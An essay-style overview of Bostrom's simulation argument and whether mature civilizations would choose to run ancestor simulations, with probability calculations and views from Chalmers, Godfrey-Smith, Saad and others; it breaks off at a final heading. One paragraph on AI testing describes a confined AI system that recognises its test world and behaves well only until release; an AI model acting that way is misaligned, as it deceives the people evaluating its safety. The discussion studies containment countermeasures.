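# Whether advanced civilizations or superintelligences would run ancestor simulations

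## What ancestor simulations are and where the question comes from

An ancestor simulation is a computer simulation of the mental lives of a civilization's ancestors, or of people much like them, detailed enough for the simulated people to be conscious. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003). He suggested that later generations might have computers powerful enough to simulate their own past many times. If they did, most people with experiences like those of the early twenty-first century would be simulated. Bostrom argued that people alive now almost certainly live in such a simulation unless nearly all civilizations either die out too early to run any or refrain from running them. Whether advanced civilizations would run them depends on what they want and permit as well as on what they can build.

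### What the computer would have to contain

In a simulated Lisbon, a woman crosses a square, buys a coffee and looks at her phone. The computer running the simulation models her brain, perhaps down to individual synapses, because her experiences depend on it, and it does the same for everybody else alive that day. It models the square, the cup and the passing tram at the scale at which people see and touch them. It can leave out the fine structure of the rock deep under the pavement, and it can use a compressed description of the stars as long as that is detailed enough for what telescopes and space probes can observe. If a chemist puts a drop of the coffee under an electron microscope, the program generates suitable detail at that moment. The phone is harder to simplify, because people design computers so that microscopic events nobody watches produce results anybody can check. Bostrom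 therefore allows that a simulation may have to represent the computers inside it down to each logic element.

Simulators with access to every simulated brain could also tell when someone was about to look closely at something and prepare it in time. If someone still noticed an anomaly, the simulators could edit that person's memory or go back a few seconds and run the scene again. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, compares the method with computer games, whose graphics engines typically draw only what a player's character sees and sometimes create the landscape as the player walks into it. He expects superintelligent AI to take such techniques much further. On this view, most of the computation goes to simulating brains rather than their surroundings.

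The philosopher David Chalmers discusses the limits of these shortcuts in the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, a supplement to his 2022 book on virtual worlds. If a bowl of ice melts in a room that stays empty for a day, a simple model that supplies the final water temperature may be enough. If a person watches the ice, the simulation needs a better model, and if a camera records it for later scientific analysis, it needs a far better one. A hurricane is riskier to simplify because it leaves traces on everything around it, and somebody may study them years later. Simulators who could control which observations people make, and when, could simplify much more.

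None of this involves simulating a complete universe. The physics paper *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) argues that no algorithm can reproduce the complete structure of physical reality, and concludes that our universe is certainly not a simulation. Even if that is true of complete universes, the woman in Lisbon needs only surroundings in which she and her neighbours notice nothing wrong. Bostrom gives the same answer to critics who calculate the resources needed to simulate everything in full.

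Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, define an ancestor simulation as one that a civilization might run of its own history "and of variations thereof", with brains modelled in enough detail to have conscious experiences. The definition therefore includes simulations of events that never happened, such as an afternoon in a Lisbon full of people who never lived.

### Bostrom's argument

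The statistical thought behind the argument is older than Bostrom's paper. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in an interview that Elon University reproduces in part, said that robots will re-create human history any number of times, whereas the original happened at most once, so that anyone who seems to be living through it is probably in a re-creation. Moravec took it for granted that the robots would bother. Bostrom left that open. By his own account he spent a couple of years trying a rough version on colleagues during conference coffee breaks before he saw, on a walk to the gym, how to make it rigorous. In its finished form he argues that at least one of three propositions is true:

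1. Almost no civilizations at humanity's present level survive to become mature. A mature civilization ("posthuman" is Bostrom's word) has most of the technology that physical law allows, and it may consist of biological beings, AI systems or both.
2. Almost no mature civilizations run a significant number of ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all conscious beings with experiences broadly like ours live in simulations.

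If propositions (1) and (2) are both false, a sizable share of civilizations reach maturity, and a sizable share of those run ancestor simulations. Each of these can run an enormous number of simulations, so simulated people vastly outnumber the people who lived the original histories, which is proposition (3). Bostrom expresses this reasoning as a short formula for the fraction of all these people who are simulated.

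Bostrom uses an analogy with DNA to move from that fraction to what a person should believe about themselves. If x percent of the population carries a DNA sequence with no visible effects, someone who hasn't been tested should be x percent confident of carrying it, however much they differ from everyone else in other ways. Likewise, someone who knew that nearly all observers like themselves were simulated, and who had no sign of being an exception, should be nearly certain of being simulated. Bostrom does not claim that nearly all such observers are simulated, and a person can accept the argument and still favor either of the other two propositions.

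Eight years later, Bostrom and Kulczycki found a gap in the original mathematics. If the civilizations that never simulate anyone had vastly larger populations before maturity than the civilizations that do, most people could live outside simulations even though most civilizations matured and simulated their past. One of the two repairs they offer assumes that these populations do not differ by an astronomical factor, and they show that the argument works if the factor is at most a million. Suppose that simulating civilizations typically have 100 billion people before maturity, roughly the number of humans born so far. The others would then need an average of more than 100 million billion for the assumption to fail. The assumption therefore seems safe, and with it at least one of the three propositions must still be true.

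All of this rests on two assumptions. The first is that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious, which philosophers call substrate-independence. The second is that a mature civilization could run huge numbers of ancestor simulations using a tiny part of its computing resources. The first assumption is disputed. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2023) doubts that experience like ours could exist in a variety of non-biological forms. If he is right, nobody will ever run an ancestor simulation in Bostrom's sense, even if they want to. If both assumptions hold, the remaining question is whether civilizations able to run these simulations would choose to.

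### What proposition (2) means

By definition, mature civilizations have the means to run ancestor simulations, so proposition (2) is only about whether they do. A civilization without the means would either fall under proposition (1), because it never matured, or be evidence that the assumption about computing power is wrong. Even well-founded doubts about feasibility therefore don't support proposition (2).

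Bostrom counts a civilization as interested if it contains at least some individuals who want to run ancestor simulations and have the resources to run a significant number. A society in which almost everyone found the idea pointless or repellent would still count if it had a few rich enthusiasts and nobody stopped them. For proposition (2) to be true, virtually every mature civilization must either lack such people or restrain them. A civilization that ran one or two ancestor simulations and then lost interest would not count as interested, because one or two is not a significant number.

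*The Simulation Argument* (Bostrom, 2009), a reply to a critic, describes proposition (2) as the possibility that almost all mature civilizations "lose interest" in creating ancestor simulations. Bostrom's 2003 paper is broader, since it also allows for civilizations whose laws reliably stop people who are still interested. The argument needs the broader reading because the number of simulated people depends on which simulations are run, and a civilization that prevents them adds as few simulated people as one that has no interest in them.

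In 2003 Bostrom saw no strong reason to favour any of the three propositions and suggested dividing confidence roughly evenly among them, which gives proposition (2) about a third. Most of what he has said since concerns the chance that humans live in a simulation. He told the journalist John Tierney, for *Our Lives, Controlled From Some Guy’s Couch* (2007), that his gut feeling, "and it's nothing more than that", was 20 percent. Two years later he wrote that humans are probably not simulated. In the 2025 FAQ he assigns the idea that they are a "substantial probability" and declines to give a number, partly because it would suggest more precision than he has. He still thinks the evidence for or against each proposition is weak and that each deserves a probability too large to neglect. He also remarks that many people find it obvious which proposition is true but disagree about which one.

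The figure of a third reflects ignorance about which proposition is true, and Bostrom did not derive it from any study of what advanced civilizations would want. Evidence about one proposition still changes the probability of the others. Bostrom points out that if humanity came close to technological maturity with no great peril in sight, early extinction would look less likely as the general fate of civilizations, and propositions (2) and (3) would both become more probable. Anyone who is confident that civilizations commonly survive, and equally confident of not being simulated, is therefore committed to proposition (2) and needs to explain why nearly all of those civilizations would choose not to run ancestor simulations.

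### Choice as one "sim blocker" among several

Chalmers prefers a more general version of the argument. He calls a simulated being a "sim". *Précis of Reality+* uses the term "sim blocker" for roughly anything that prevents the creation of many more humanlike beings in simulated worlds than in unsimulated ones. Chalmers concludes that either there are sim blockers or we are probably sims. Two of the blockers are Bostrom's: civilizations die before they can create sims, or they choose not to. Chalmers adds that intelligent sims might be impossible, conscious sims might be impossible, simulations might take too much computing power, or simulators might avoid putting anyone conscious in their simulations.

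In the *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers objects to how Bostrom sorts these possibilities. Bostrom assumes that consciousness is possible in computers and that computing power will be ample, but he puts extinction and choice in his conclusion. Chalmers finds this division fairly arbitrary because the assumptions are themselves open to doubt. His objection is reasonable, but it matters little to an inquiry into choice. The two assumptions rule out the impossibility of conscious sims and a shortage of computing power. They don't rule out the impossibility of intelligent sims, and Chalmers thinks a further assumption that did so would be far from obviously correct. Apart from that possibility and extinction, the remaining blockers are choices a civilization could make, either not to simulate people at all or to simulate them in a way that leaves none of them conscious.

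Chalmers mentions one more blocker, which is that humanity might be the only unsimulated humanlike population. Proposition (2) would then be less demanding, because only one civilization would have to die out or refrain from running simulations. He finds that more plausible at the outset than the same outcome across a great many civilizations. Bostrom, who has a large number of civilizations in mind, holds that proposition (2) requires them to converge strongly in how they develop.

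### Wanting to, being free to, and what would be inside

Tierney thought the odds that we live in a simulation might be better than even, partly because millions of people already immersed themselves in Second Life, SimCity and World of Warcraft. If the owners of future supercomputers were anything like those players, he reasoned, they would run simulations for the chance to control history. This inference treats three questions with separate answers as one.

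The popularity of such games bears on whether anyone would want ancestor simulations. Godfrey-Smith thinks simulators are unlikely to run them for either science or recreation. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that simulators would have the same reasons people have for running simulations today, including science, engineering and prediction, though ethics, expense or lack of interest might outweigh them. He adds that Godfrey-Smith's doubt does not affect the argument, since anyone who thinks simulators would lack a motive is accepting proposition (2).

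Whether those who want such simulations would be free to run them depends on power and law, and the games offer no evidence about this. For the argument, a mature civilization counts as *willing* only if it, or someone in it, wants to run ancestor simulations, has the means, and faces no effective obstacle. Bostrom notes that even if all advanced civilizations came to regard ancestor simulations as immoral, preventing them would also require a social structure capable of enforcing a ban.

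It is also uncertain whether the simulated people would be conscious, as we are. The residents of SimCity are not, and a civilization could freely and eagerly run vast numbers of historical models populated only by such characters. It would then have run no ancestor simulations and would count towards proposition (2). Bostrom also considers mixed cases, in which a few fully simulated people live among "shadow-people" whom the computer simulates only well enough that the others notice nothing suspicious. He doubts that shadow-people would necessarily take much less computing power, and he is not sure that anything could behave exactly like a human being without feeling anything.

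Simulators might also create conscious beings who resemble nobody in their own past. Bostrom concentrates on ancestor simulations because the inference from "most such observers are simulated" to "I am probably simulated" is stronger when the observers resemble one another. Chalmers would count every simulation that contains experiences broadly like ours, regardless of whose history it depicts. This can only raise the number of simulated people counted, which could then include many people like us created by a civilization with no curiosity about its ancestors.

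## How rare willing simulators would have to be

Bostrom connects the willingness of civilizations to the share of simulated people with a short formula:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N_I) / (f_P × f_I × N_I + 1)

Here f_sim is the fraction of human-type observers who are simulated, where human-type observers are conscious beings with experiences broadly like ours. f_P is the fraction of civilizations at humanity's level that reach maturity, f_I is the fraction of mature civilizations that are willing to run ancestor simulations, and N_I is the average number that a willing civilization runs. The product of these last three terms is the average number of simulated histories for each original one, and the 1 in the denominator stands for the original. Half of human-type observers are simulated if the product is 1, and 99 percent are if it is 99.

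Two of the three terms are fractions and can't exceed 1, but N_I is limited only by computing power, which Bostrom expects to be enormous. He assumes 100 billion people living 50 years each, and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain. By those figures, simulating all of human history would take between 10^34 and 10^37 operations. (Bostrom gives a range ten times lower, which makes little difference at this scale.) A computer with the mass of a large planet might perform 10^42 operations per second. Even at the highest estimate, a millionth of its capacity could run a million histories in about six months.

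Suppose that one civilization in ten reaches maturity and that each willing civilization runs a million simulations. Simulated people are then a minority only if fewer than about one mature civilization in 100,000 is willing. For them to make up less than 1 percent of observers, the figure has to be below about one in ten million. Other values of N_I give very different limits:

| Simulations run by each willing civilization | Willing share below which simulated people are a minority | Willing share below which they are under 1% |
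|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | about 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 trillion | 1 in 100 billion | about 1 in 10 trillion |

(All rows assume f_P = 0.1.)

If one mature civilization in ten is willing and each runs only ten simulations, about 9 percent of observers are simulated. Most people can therefore live outside simulations without near-universal abstention, as long as willing civilizations run few. But N_I is the average number of simulations per willing civilization, and one prolific civilization can raise it greatly. If 999 willing civilizations run ten simulations each and the thousandth runs a billion, the average is about a million. Without near-universal abstention, then, nearly all willing civilizations would have to limit how many simulations they run.

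### What counts as a significant number

Proposition (2) concerns civilizations that run a "significant number" of ancestor simulations, and the table shows why that phrase needs a figure. Wehr (2017) calculated it in *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*. Bostrom and Kulczycki stated the assumption that non-simulating civilizations have at most a million times the population of simulating ones, but Wehr found that their proof did not use it. With that assumption, and with their thresholds of 1 percent for the first two propositions and 99 percent for the third, a significant number has to be about 990 billion, so a civilization that ran 900 billion simulations would not count as running a significant number.

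Bostrom's planetary computer could still do that, since at full power it would need about six months to run a trillion histories. Wehr also gives a version with smaller numbers. If the two kinds of civilization do not differ in population, and at least half of all mature civilizations run 200 or more ancestor simulations, then either at least 99 percent of civilizations fail to reach maturity, or people like us are more likely than not to be simulated.

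Bostrom and Kulczycki's second repair removes population size from the calculation. They rank people by how close they were born to the making of the first one-megahertz processor, and consider only the person ranked one billionth. A history contains at most one such person, whatever its population, so comparing simulated with unsimulated people of that rank means comparing simulated with unsimulated histories. Wehr objects that a person's rank leaves out relevant evidence. For example, someone who also knows that their civilization has large nuclear arsenals has some reason to think it will die out before it can simulate anyone.

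### Why a few enthusiasts are enough

A few free individuals with the means are enough to make a civilization willing, so f_I depends almost entirely on its most eager members. Suppose a mature civilization has ten billion members, each with the resources to run many ancestor simulations and an independent one-in-a-billion chance of wanting to run them and going ahead. On average, ten members will do so, and the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 22,000. For f_I to fall to one in 100,000, each individual's chance would have to be about one in a million billion.

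Civilizations would also have to keep abstaining. Bostrom and Kulczycki point out that a mature civilization might survive for many millions of years and settle many millions of planets. If a ban lapsed for one day on one planet, a millionth of a planetary computer's capacity would be enough to simulate more than 5,000 complete histories.

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard (2020), in *Probability and consequences of living inside a computer simulation*, reach a similar conclusion from the computing power available to individuals. Physical law allows roughly 10^50 operations per second for each kilogram of matter. At a billionth of that limit, a computer with the mass of one human brain could run about 10^25 simulated brains in real time. They conclude that even if laws or taboos forbid simulating conscious people, rare violations are enough to make the simulated share of people non-negligible.

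Their version of the formula shows how rare breaches of the taboo could be. It replaces f_P, f_I and N_I with the fraction of a civilization's people who ever have such computers, the fraction of that computing power used to simulate minds, and the number of brains each owner could simulate. If a tenth of all the people in a civilization's history own such a computer, one owner in a trillion breaks the taboo, and that owner uses a trillionth of the machine's computing power, then about 58 percent of all people are simulated. This figure doesn't account for the computing power needed to simulate their surroundings.

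Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard nonetheless doubt that simulated people are a majority, because simulations may contain further simulations. If a simulated civilization matures and builds powerful computers, the original computer has to carry out their operations too, and it probably needs more than two of its own operations for each of theirs. If civilizations at every level behave alike, each level then has less than half as many people as the level that runs it, and simulated people make up less than 50 percent of the total, however powerful the original computer is. This reasoning applies only if simulators let their creations mature and compute freely. Bostrom answers that simulators could cap a simulated civilization's use of computing power, or end its history once that use became excessive. Simulations that cover only the period before maturity would not need this extra computation, so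 the point about rare breaches still applies to them.

### A common cause instead of many separate choices

If a thousand mature civilizations decide independently whether to run ancestor simulations, and each has a 40 percent chance of abstaining, about 600 will be willing. The chance that all thousand abstain is roughly 1 in 10^398, and the chance that nearly all abstain is also negligible. Independent decisions make willing civilizations extremely rare only if every civilization is almost certain to abstain, and something must explain why that is so everywhere. So believing proposition (2) in effect means believing that a common cause acts on nearly all mature civilizations.

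Such a cause requires no contact between civilizations. The same moral argument might persuade them all, the same costs might deter them, or the same kind of social order might suppress the few who disagree. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* proposes fear of being shut down by their own simulators as the cause, which they would all share because reasoning that is sound for one civilization is sound for every other. Bostrom infers that if proposition (2) is true, mature societies must be very unlike human ones, with no fairly wealthy, independent people who have the full range of human desires and are free to act on them.

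The cause would also have to stop nearly all mature civilizations. With f_P at 0.1 and a million simulations for each willing civilization, a moral argument that stopped 99 percent of mature civilizations would still leave 99.9 percent of human-type observers simulated. Several weaker causes might be enough together. If five obstacles each independently stopped nine civilizations in ten, only one in 100,000 would get past all five. But the obstacles may well not be independent. A civilization unmoved by the usual moral objections might also have unusual laws and interests, which would make it more likely than average to get past the other obstacles.

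### What a 40 percent credence means

Someone who says "there is a 40 percent chance that mature civilizations abstain" could mean two things. If each civilization independently has a 40 percent chance of abstaining, then in a large population 60 percent are willing. With the same values as before, 99.998 percent of observers are simulated, and proposition (2) is false. If instead there is a 40 percent chance that a common cause stops nearly all civilizations, there is a 60 percent chance that almost everybody is simulated, and otherwise almost nobody is. On a simple reading, the speaker should then be about 60 percent confident of being simulated.

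Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, uses an all-or-nothing credence of this second kind. He merges the first two propositions into one hypothesis, that nobody ever simulates conscious beings, whether for lack of ability or by choice. Having no reason to favor this hypothesis or its denial, he gives each a probability of one half. If there are ten simulated realities and one original, the chance of living in a simulated one is half of 10/11, or about 45 percent. More simulations bring the chance closer to 50 percent, but never all the way. This ceiling comes from the starting probability, so someone who started with Bostrom's even division among three propositions would get a ceiling of about a third.

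A person's credence about what civilizations do may already depend on whether that person is simulated. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, describes someone who thinks that, if they are not simulated, there is a 90 percent chance that nobody simulates people like them and a 10 percent chance that there are 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio is 10 to 1, even though the actual ratio is probably zero. Thomas proves that this person's odds of being simulated are at least 10 to 1. For every nine units of probability on being unsimulated in a world without simulations, the person puts one unit on being unsimulated in a world with them. Simulated people are 100 times as numerous in that second world, so the person must put 100 units on being one of them, which makes 100 units for being simulated and ten against. The person's overall confidence that nobody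 runs such simulations is therefore about 8 percent, compared with 90 percent on the assumption of being unsimulated.

The same reasoning changes what a 40 percent credence in a common cause implies. If someone holds that credence assuming they are unsimulated, and thinks that without the cause there would be 60,000 simulated people for each unsimulated one, their odds of being simulated are at least 36,000 to 1. To have 40 percent credence in the cause overall, they would have to think it more than 99.99 percent likely assuming they are unsimulated.

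Kipping's result is so different from Thomas's because his probability of one half is not conditional on our being unsimulated. Thomas has a good reason to use a conditional probability. Evidence about computers and human motives is evidence about the unsimulated world only if we live in it, so it is natural to assume that we do when basing an estimate on that evidence. But his conclusion also requires that people have little other evidence about whether they are simulated, and he discusses a possible exception. We ordinarily think we know that the universe is vast and mostly lifeless. If we do know this, it is evidence that we are not simulated, because most simulators would probably build only a small inhabited region and make the rest look real. Thomas suggests that we may not know it, because the high expected number of simulations undermines our trust in how things look. He considers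 this position defensible but admits that he has no compelling argument for it.

Very low credences are possible too. Chalmers suggested that even a sceptic should give at least 10 percent to the possibility of conscious humanlike simulations and another 10 percent to somebody creating many of them, which makes 1 percent for both. In *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) accepts the first figure but considers the second far too high. Someone would have to simulate billions of people in enough detail to include all their hot showers and skateboard crashes, and the harder this is, the more commitment it takes. This difficulty could be a common cause, since every civilization would face it. It matters much less if, as Bostrom assumes, simulations would take almost none of a mature civilization's resources.

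### Few civilizations, or one decision-maker in each

A common cause is needed only if there are many mature civilizations. If each has an independent 40 percent chance of abstaining, the chance that all abstain is 6.4 percent for three civilizations and about 0.01 percent for ten. Chalmers raised the possibility that only one ever exists. In that case, f_I can only be 0 or 1, and proposition (2) has a 40 percent chance of being true without any convergence.

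This exception would not apply in a very large universe. Some civilizations there would almost certainly run ancestor simulations, so proposition (2) could be true only if they made up a negligible fraction of the mature ones, and luck among a handful of civilizations could not produce that result. Bostrom thinks our universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible human observation occurs somewhere and the total numbers of simulated and unsimulated people may both be infinite. He proposes comparing densities instead of totals, by measuring the fraction of observers within a sphere who are simulated and finding the value it approaches as the sphere grows without limit.

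A civilization might also have a single decision-maker with complete control over its computers. It could then abstain without needing billions of potential enthusiasts to agree or hold back. This would make abstention much easier within each civilization, but different civilizations could still choose differently. If a tenth of civilizations matured and only one in a hundred of their rulers chose to run a million ancestor simulations, 99.9 percent of observers would still be simulated. A ruler in favour of simulating could also devote a whole civilization's resources to it, which would raise N_I. Proposition (2) would depend on one choice only if there were a single mature civilization under a single decision-maker, and that choice would have to hold for as long as the civilization lasted.

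## Simulating the past for science, history and forecasting

Historical research is probably the most obvious reason to run ancestor simulations, because historians can't repeat the past. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) gives the example of New Woman novels, fiction about independent women that may have changed attitudes to marriage in the early twentieth century. Scholars can read the novels and trace the attitudes, but they can't rerun the period without the books, so how much the novels changed those attitudes remains largely speculative. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (Wilkens, 2026) proposes using generative AI to simulate how a culture produces its literature, so that researchers could run controlled experiments on literary history at low cost.

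In an interview for Scientific American's *Too Hard For Science?*, Bostrom imagined such an experiment at full scale. Researchers would clear the Earth of everyone except a few bands of hunter-gatherers, erase all traces of civilization, wait several thousand years, record what happened and start again. With enough repetitions, they would learn whether nearly every history produces the same basic technologies, how often a stable world government appears, and whether people always arrive at similar religious and moral ideas. If the runs continued past the present day, researchers would also learn how often advanced technology wipes out a civilization and what the surviving civilizations did differently. Bostrom added that a mature civilization could do all this much faster and more cheaply on a computer.

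Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, explains why researchers would strongly want to simulate the past. With a simulation that obeys the laws of nature and lets them change the starting conditions, they can find out what would have happened otherwise. They can also separate causes from correlations, which is very hard to do with records alone.

### A nuclear crisis run a thousand times

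In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the two governments came close to nuclear war before reaching a settlement. Historians would like to know how close they came. The peaceful ending is weak evidence, since even a 50 percent chance of war would have left an equal chance of peace. Governments want such estimates too. Kaufman, Paine and colleagues (2012) describe a massive American investment in scenarios, simulations and forecasts since the Second World War in *'General, I Have Fought Just as Many Nuclear Wars as You Have'*.

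A mature civilization could run a thousand simulations that begin on 1 October 1962. All would match the historical records but differ in details the records leave open, such as how well the president slept or which officer was on duty at a radar station. If 130 of them ended in nuclear war, the estimated chance of war would be 13 percent, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

To find out what mattered, the researchers change one thing at a time. President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over air strikes on the missile sites. The researchers return to the moment of that decision in each of the thousand runs and have him order the air strikes instead. This time, 390 runs end in war. The two sets of runs were identical up to that moment, so the decision caused the extra 260 wars. Historical records can't provide this comparison because the real Kennedy decided only once.

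The margin of error covers only chance variation between runs. If the simulated leaders are slightly more cautious than the real ones were, every run has that bias, and a million more runs would narrow the margin without correcting the mistake. The result also depends on how likely the researchers think each variation in the starting conditions was. They could test their model on other crises, but each of those also had only one outcome.

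A study like this would create about a twentieth as much simulated life as a single run of all human history. A thousand one-month runs simulating all of the roughly 3.1 billion people alive in 1962 would contain about 260 billion years of human experience, whereas one run of all human history would contain about 5 trillion by Bostrom's figures.

Questions about longer periods require far more simulation. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, Saad (2023) suggests estimating the likelihood of nuclear war by simulating many variations of the twenty-first century and counting how often war occurs. Researchers would have to simulate the whole century, because runs that begin in the middle of a crisis can't show how often crises arise. If eight billion people are alive at any time, a thousand simulated centuries contain as much experience as about 160 complete human histories.

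### Which research would need ancestors

The philosopher Saad describes a wide range of research that simulated societies would make possible. Researchers could measure how often climate catastrophes lead to wars or pandemics. They could identify in advance technologies that destroy any civilization that creates them without precautions, and test safeguards before relying on them. They could also study how values change by giving populations different starting mixtures of values, such as religious and secular ones, and observing which last and which become impossible to dislodge.

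Most of this is research into dangers, and Saad has humanity's next century in mind. A mature civilization has already survived its nuclear age, so to study the dangers it still faces, it would simulate its contemporaries and descendants. Greene makes the related point that simulators might well study the future, but if we are in a simulation, it must be about their past, because we haven't yet invented the technology. Civilizations that can't yet run the simulations therefore have the strongest practical reasons to study catastrophes like ours. A mature civilization might still want a general theory of how societies fail, or an idea of how rival powers elsewhere are likely to behave.

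Two of Saad's other proposals would still interest a mature civilization. One concerns the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no other civilizations when the universe seems to offer so many chances for them to arise. Somewhere between lifeless matter and a civilization visible across space, there must be at least one step that almost nothing gets past. Simulations could show whether that step comes early, perhaps at the origin of life, or late, when a technological civilization destroys itself. Studying the early steps would mostly mean simulating chemistry and microbes, without any people, while studying the late ones would require simulating many civilizations at about our stage.

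The other proposal would test an argument about morality. Some philosophers argue that evolution shaped our moral beliefs without regard to whether they are true, so if there are objective moral facts, we could have got them right only by luck. This argument assumes that a slightly different evolutionary history would have given us different moral beliefs. Saad proposes testing this assumption by simulating evolution under many conditions and comparing the moral beliefs of any humanlike creatures that result. Wide differences would strengthen the argument, while close agreement would remove its main premise. A civilization deciding how to use a galaxy's resources might care a lot about the answer, and it could get one only by simulating creatures with moral beliefs.

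Jenkins (2006), in *Historical Simulations*, predicted that a future society would very likely have the ability and motivation to run large numbers of completely realistic historical simulations. In a message to an academic mailing list the same year, Jenkins named four uses for them: nostalgia, historical research, trials of new kinds of AI, and keeping a backup of civilization in case of disaster. Apart from nostalgia, which belongs with remembrance, only historical research would clearly require large numbers of simulated ancestors. A backup would preserve present people and culture, and one copy, or a few in different places, would be enough.

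Testing AI could take many simulations. Saad describes confining a possibly dangerous system to a virtual world until its makers know whether it is safe to release. The system might realize where it is and behave well only until its release. The makers could respond by placing one simulation inside another, so a system that escaped the inner one would still be confined. They could also delay rewards and punishments unpredictably, so a released system could never be sure the test was over. But the test world has to resemble the world the system will enter, which for a mature civilization is its own present. Only civilizations at about our stage would therefore have reason to fill it with people like us.

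Saad thinks it more than 90 percent likely that humans will run thousands of large social simulations within a century, for research, entertainment or economic purposes, unless catastrophe or regulation halts technological progress. He calls a simulation large if it models at least tens of thousands of minds, and he expects most to contain no conscious minds. If large simulations with conscious minds become feasible, he thinks there is about a 25 percent chance that humanity won't run them on a large scale. Proposition (2) requires nearly every civilization to abstain, and a 25 percent chance that humanity abstains falls far short of that, unless whatever stopped humanity would also stop nearly every other civilization.

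### Why so many, and why everybody?

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, doubts that research would lead to ancestor simulations. He asks why anyone would bother, why they would run so many, and why a research project would simulate a whole world instead of something "very local in space and time". He thinks the simulation argument loses much of its force when its defenders answer "who knows why they'd do it?", because the argument is supposed to start from what we already believe about science and what intelligent agents want.

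Chalmers expects simulators to share today's motives of science, engineering and prediction. For example, he says that if simulating whole universes became practical, scientists would want to run many with different physical laws to learn what kinds of universe are possible. These motives are a good reason to run simulations in general but a weaker reason to run ancestor simulations, because universes with other laws might contain nobody like us, and engineers can simulate a bridge without simulating conscious pedestrians.

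Greene better explains why we should expect many simulations if their purpose is research into causes. Someone who wants to know what caused the First World War has to run a very large number of simulations with different starting conditions and look for trends, whereas one or a few would be enough to experience the war.

Chalmers explains why simulators would include a whole world in a reply to the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who had suggested a simulation of one city with nothing beyond its edge. Suppose the city is New York and a resident comes home from San Francisco. Producing her detailed memories of the trip takes a detailed model of San Francisco. If she spent an hour on a video call with a friend in California, the simulation has to generate his half of the conversation, and Chalmers thinks this would take close to a full simulation of him. The friend talks about his own friends,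 who sometimes appear on screen themselves, so the simulation of one city soon needs most of the world's population. Chalmers sees no natural stopping point between simulating a person alone in a room for a few minutes and simulating most of the Earth.

Brief simulations of one person would take much less computing power than large ones, so there might be many more of them. But a large simulation contains billions of people, so Chalmers calculates that even with a million tiny simulations for every large one, the large ones would hold about a thousand times as many people. He also thinks large simulations have clear uses in science and prediction, and finds it hard to see why anyone would want the tiny ones. He is tentative about all this, and allows at least a one in ten chance that, if we are simulated, our simulation is a small one.

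His argument applies best to the modern world. He concedes that simulators might manage with a fairly isolated population from an earlier era, and a historian studying how a medieval village survived a famine could leave out most of the planet. Godfrey-Smith's question is therefore still a good one for much of history. It is weaker for the twenty-first century, the period that matters for whether we are simulated, because people on every continent now talk to one another daily.

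Neither philosopher estimates how many civilizations would act on these motives. Chalmers shows that there is a recognizable reason to simulate, but not that civilizations would act on it. Godfrey-Smith shows that a general appeal to science doesn't establish that anyone would simulate billions of people many times over. But a weak motive isn't enough to make proposition (2) true, because the proposition requires that almost no mature civilization contain even one historian with the means, desire and freedom to run these simulations.

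### Would a superior intellect need to run anything?

Bostrom himself suggested that mature civilizations might not run ancestor simulations for research, because they might be so far above us intellectually that the simulations would have negligible scientific value for them. They could already know what the simulations would show, or work it out by easier means.

Saad gives six reasons not to assume that superintelligence will make research simulations obsolete before they arrive. Four of them concern the order of events over the coming decades:

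- The first AI systems with general human abilities might be copies of human brains, with superintelligence still decades away. (He already thought this less plausible in 2023 than it had once seemed.)
- Safety concerns might prevent anyone from building a superintelligence.
- Developers might need large simulations to test a superintelligence before they release it.
- Superintelligence might at first be too expensive or scarce to use for this kind of research.

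These are good reasons for people today to take research simulations seriously, but they don't answer Bostrom's doubt, because those decades are in a mature civilization's past.

Saad's other two reasons do bear on it. Even a superintelligence has limited computing power, so it can't predict the exact course of a society or a climate from fundamental physics and has to approximate, often by simulation. Its superiority might also be limited to narrow fields where exact long-term prediction is possible, which would leave simulation as the best way to forecast everything else. Both reasons make it likely that a superintelligence would run some kind of simulation. They don't show that it would simulate people brain by brain, which is only one way to approximate a society and takes a great deal of computing power.

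Forecasting a society's course requires simulation if nobody can predict it without computing each step. An astronomer can use a formula to find where a planet orbiting a single star will be in a thousand years, without working through the years in between. Nobody has such a formula for next week's weather, so forecasters calculate the state of the atmosphere a few minutes at a time. If societies are like the weather in this respect, even a superintelligence would have to work through a history to learn how it ends.

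But researchers who ask how often a crisis leads to war don't need to know how any particular run ends. An insurance company can predict fairly well how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones. A superintelligence might likewise find statistical laws that give the frequency of war, even if the only way to predict the outcome of a single crisis is to simulate it. Such laws are easiest to imagine if individual accidents cancel out and leave the large patterns of history unchanged. If a war can depend on one tired officer's judgement, the simulation has to represent that judgement, and researchers need many runs to cover the ways it could go.

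Bostrom told Scientific American that the aim would be to recreate the general patterns of human history, so the simulators wouldn't need to model every molecule. He guessed that they might still have to model every neuron, in which case the people would be conscious. But the same reasoning may apply to neurons, which may also be unnecessary for reproducing the general patterns. That would not settle whether simplified people without experiences would work equally well, and research would create conscious simulated people only if they would not.

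A civilization could test a simplified model by comparing it with full simulations. Its recorded history would be a poor substitute for those simulations because it contains only one outcome for each event. So even a civilization that ended up relying on simplified models might first run some full simulations to check them, unless it understood human minds well enough to know in advance that the simplified models worked.

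### Why the subjects would not know

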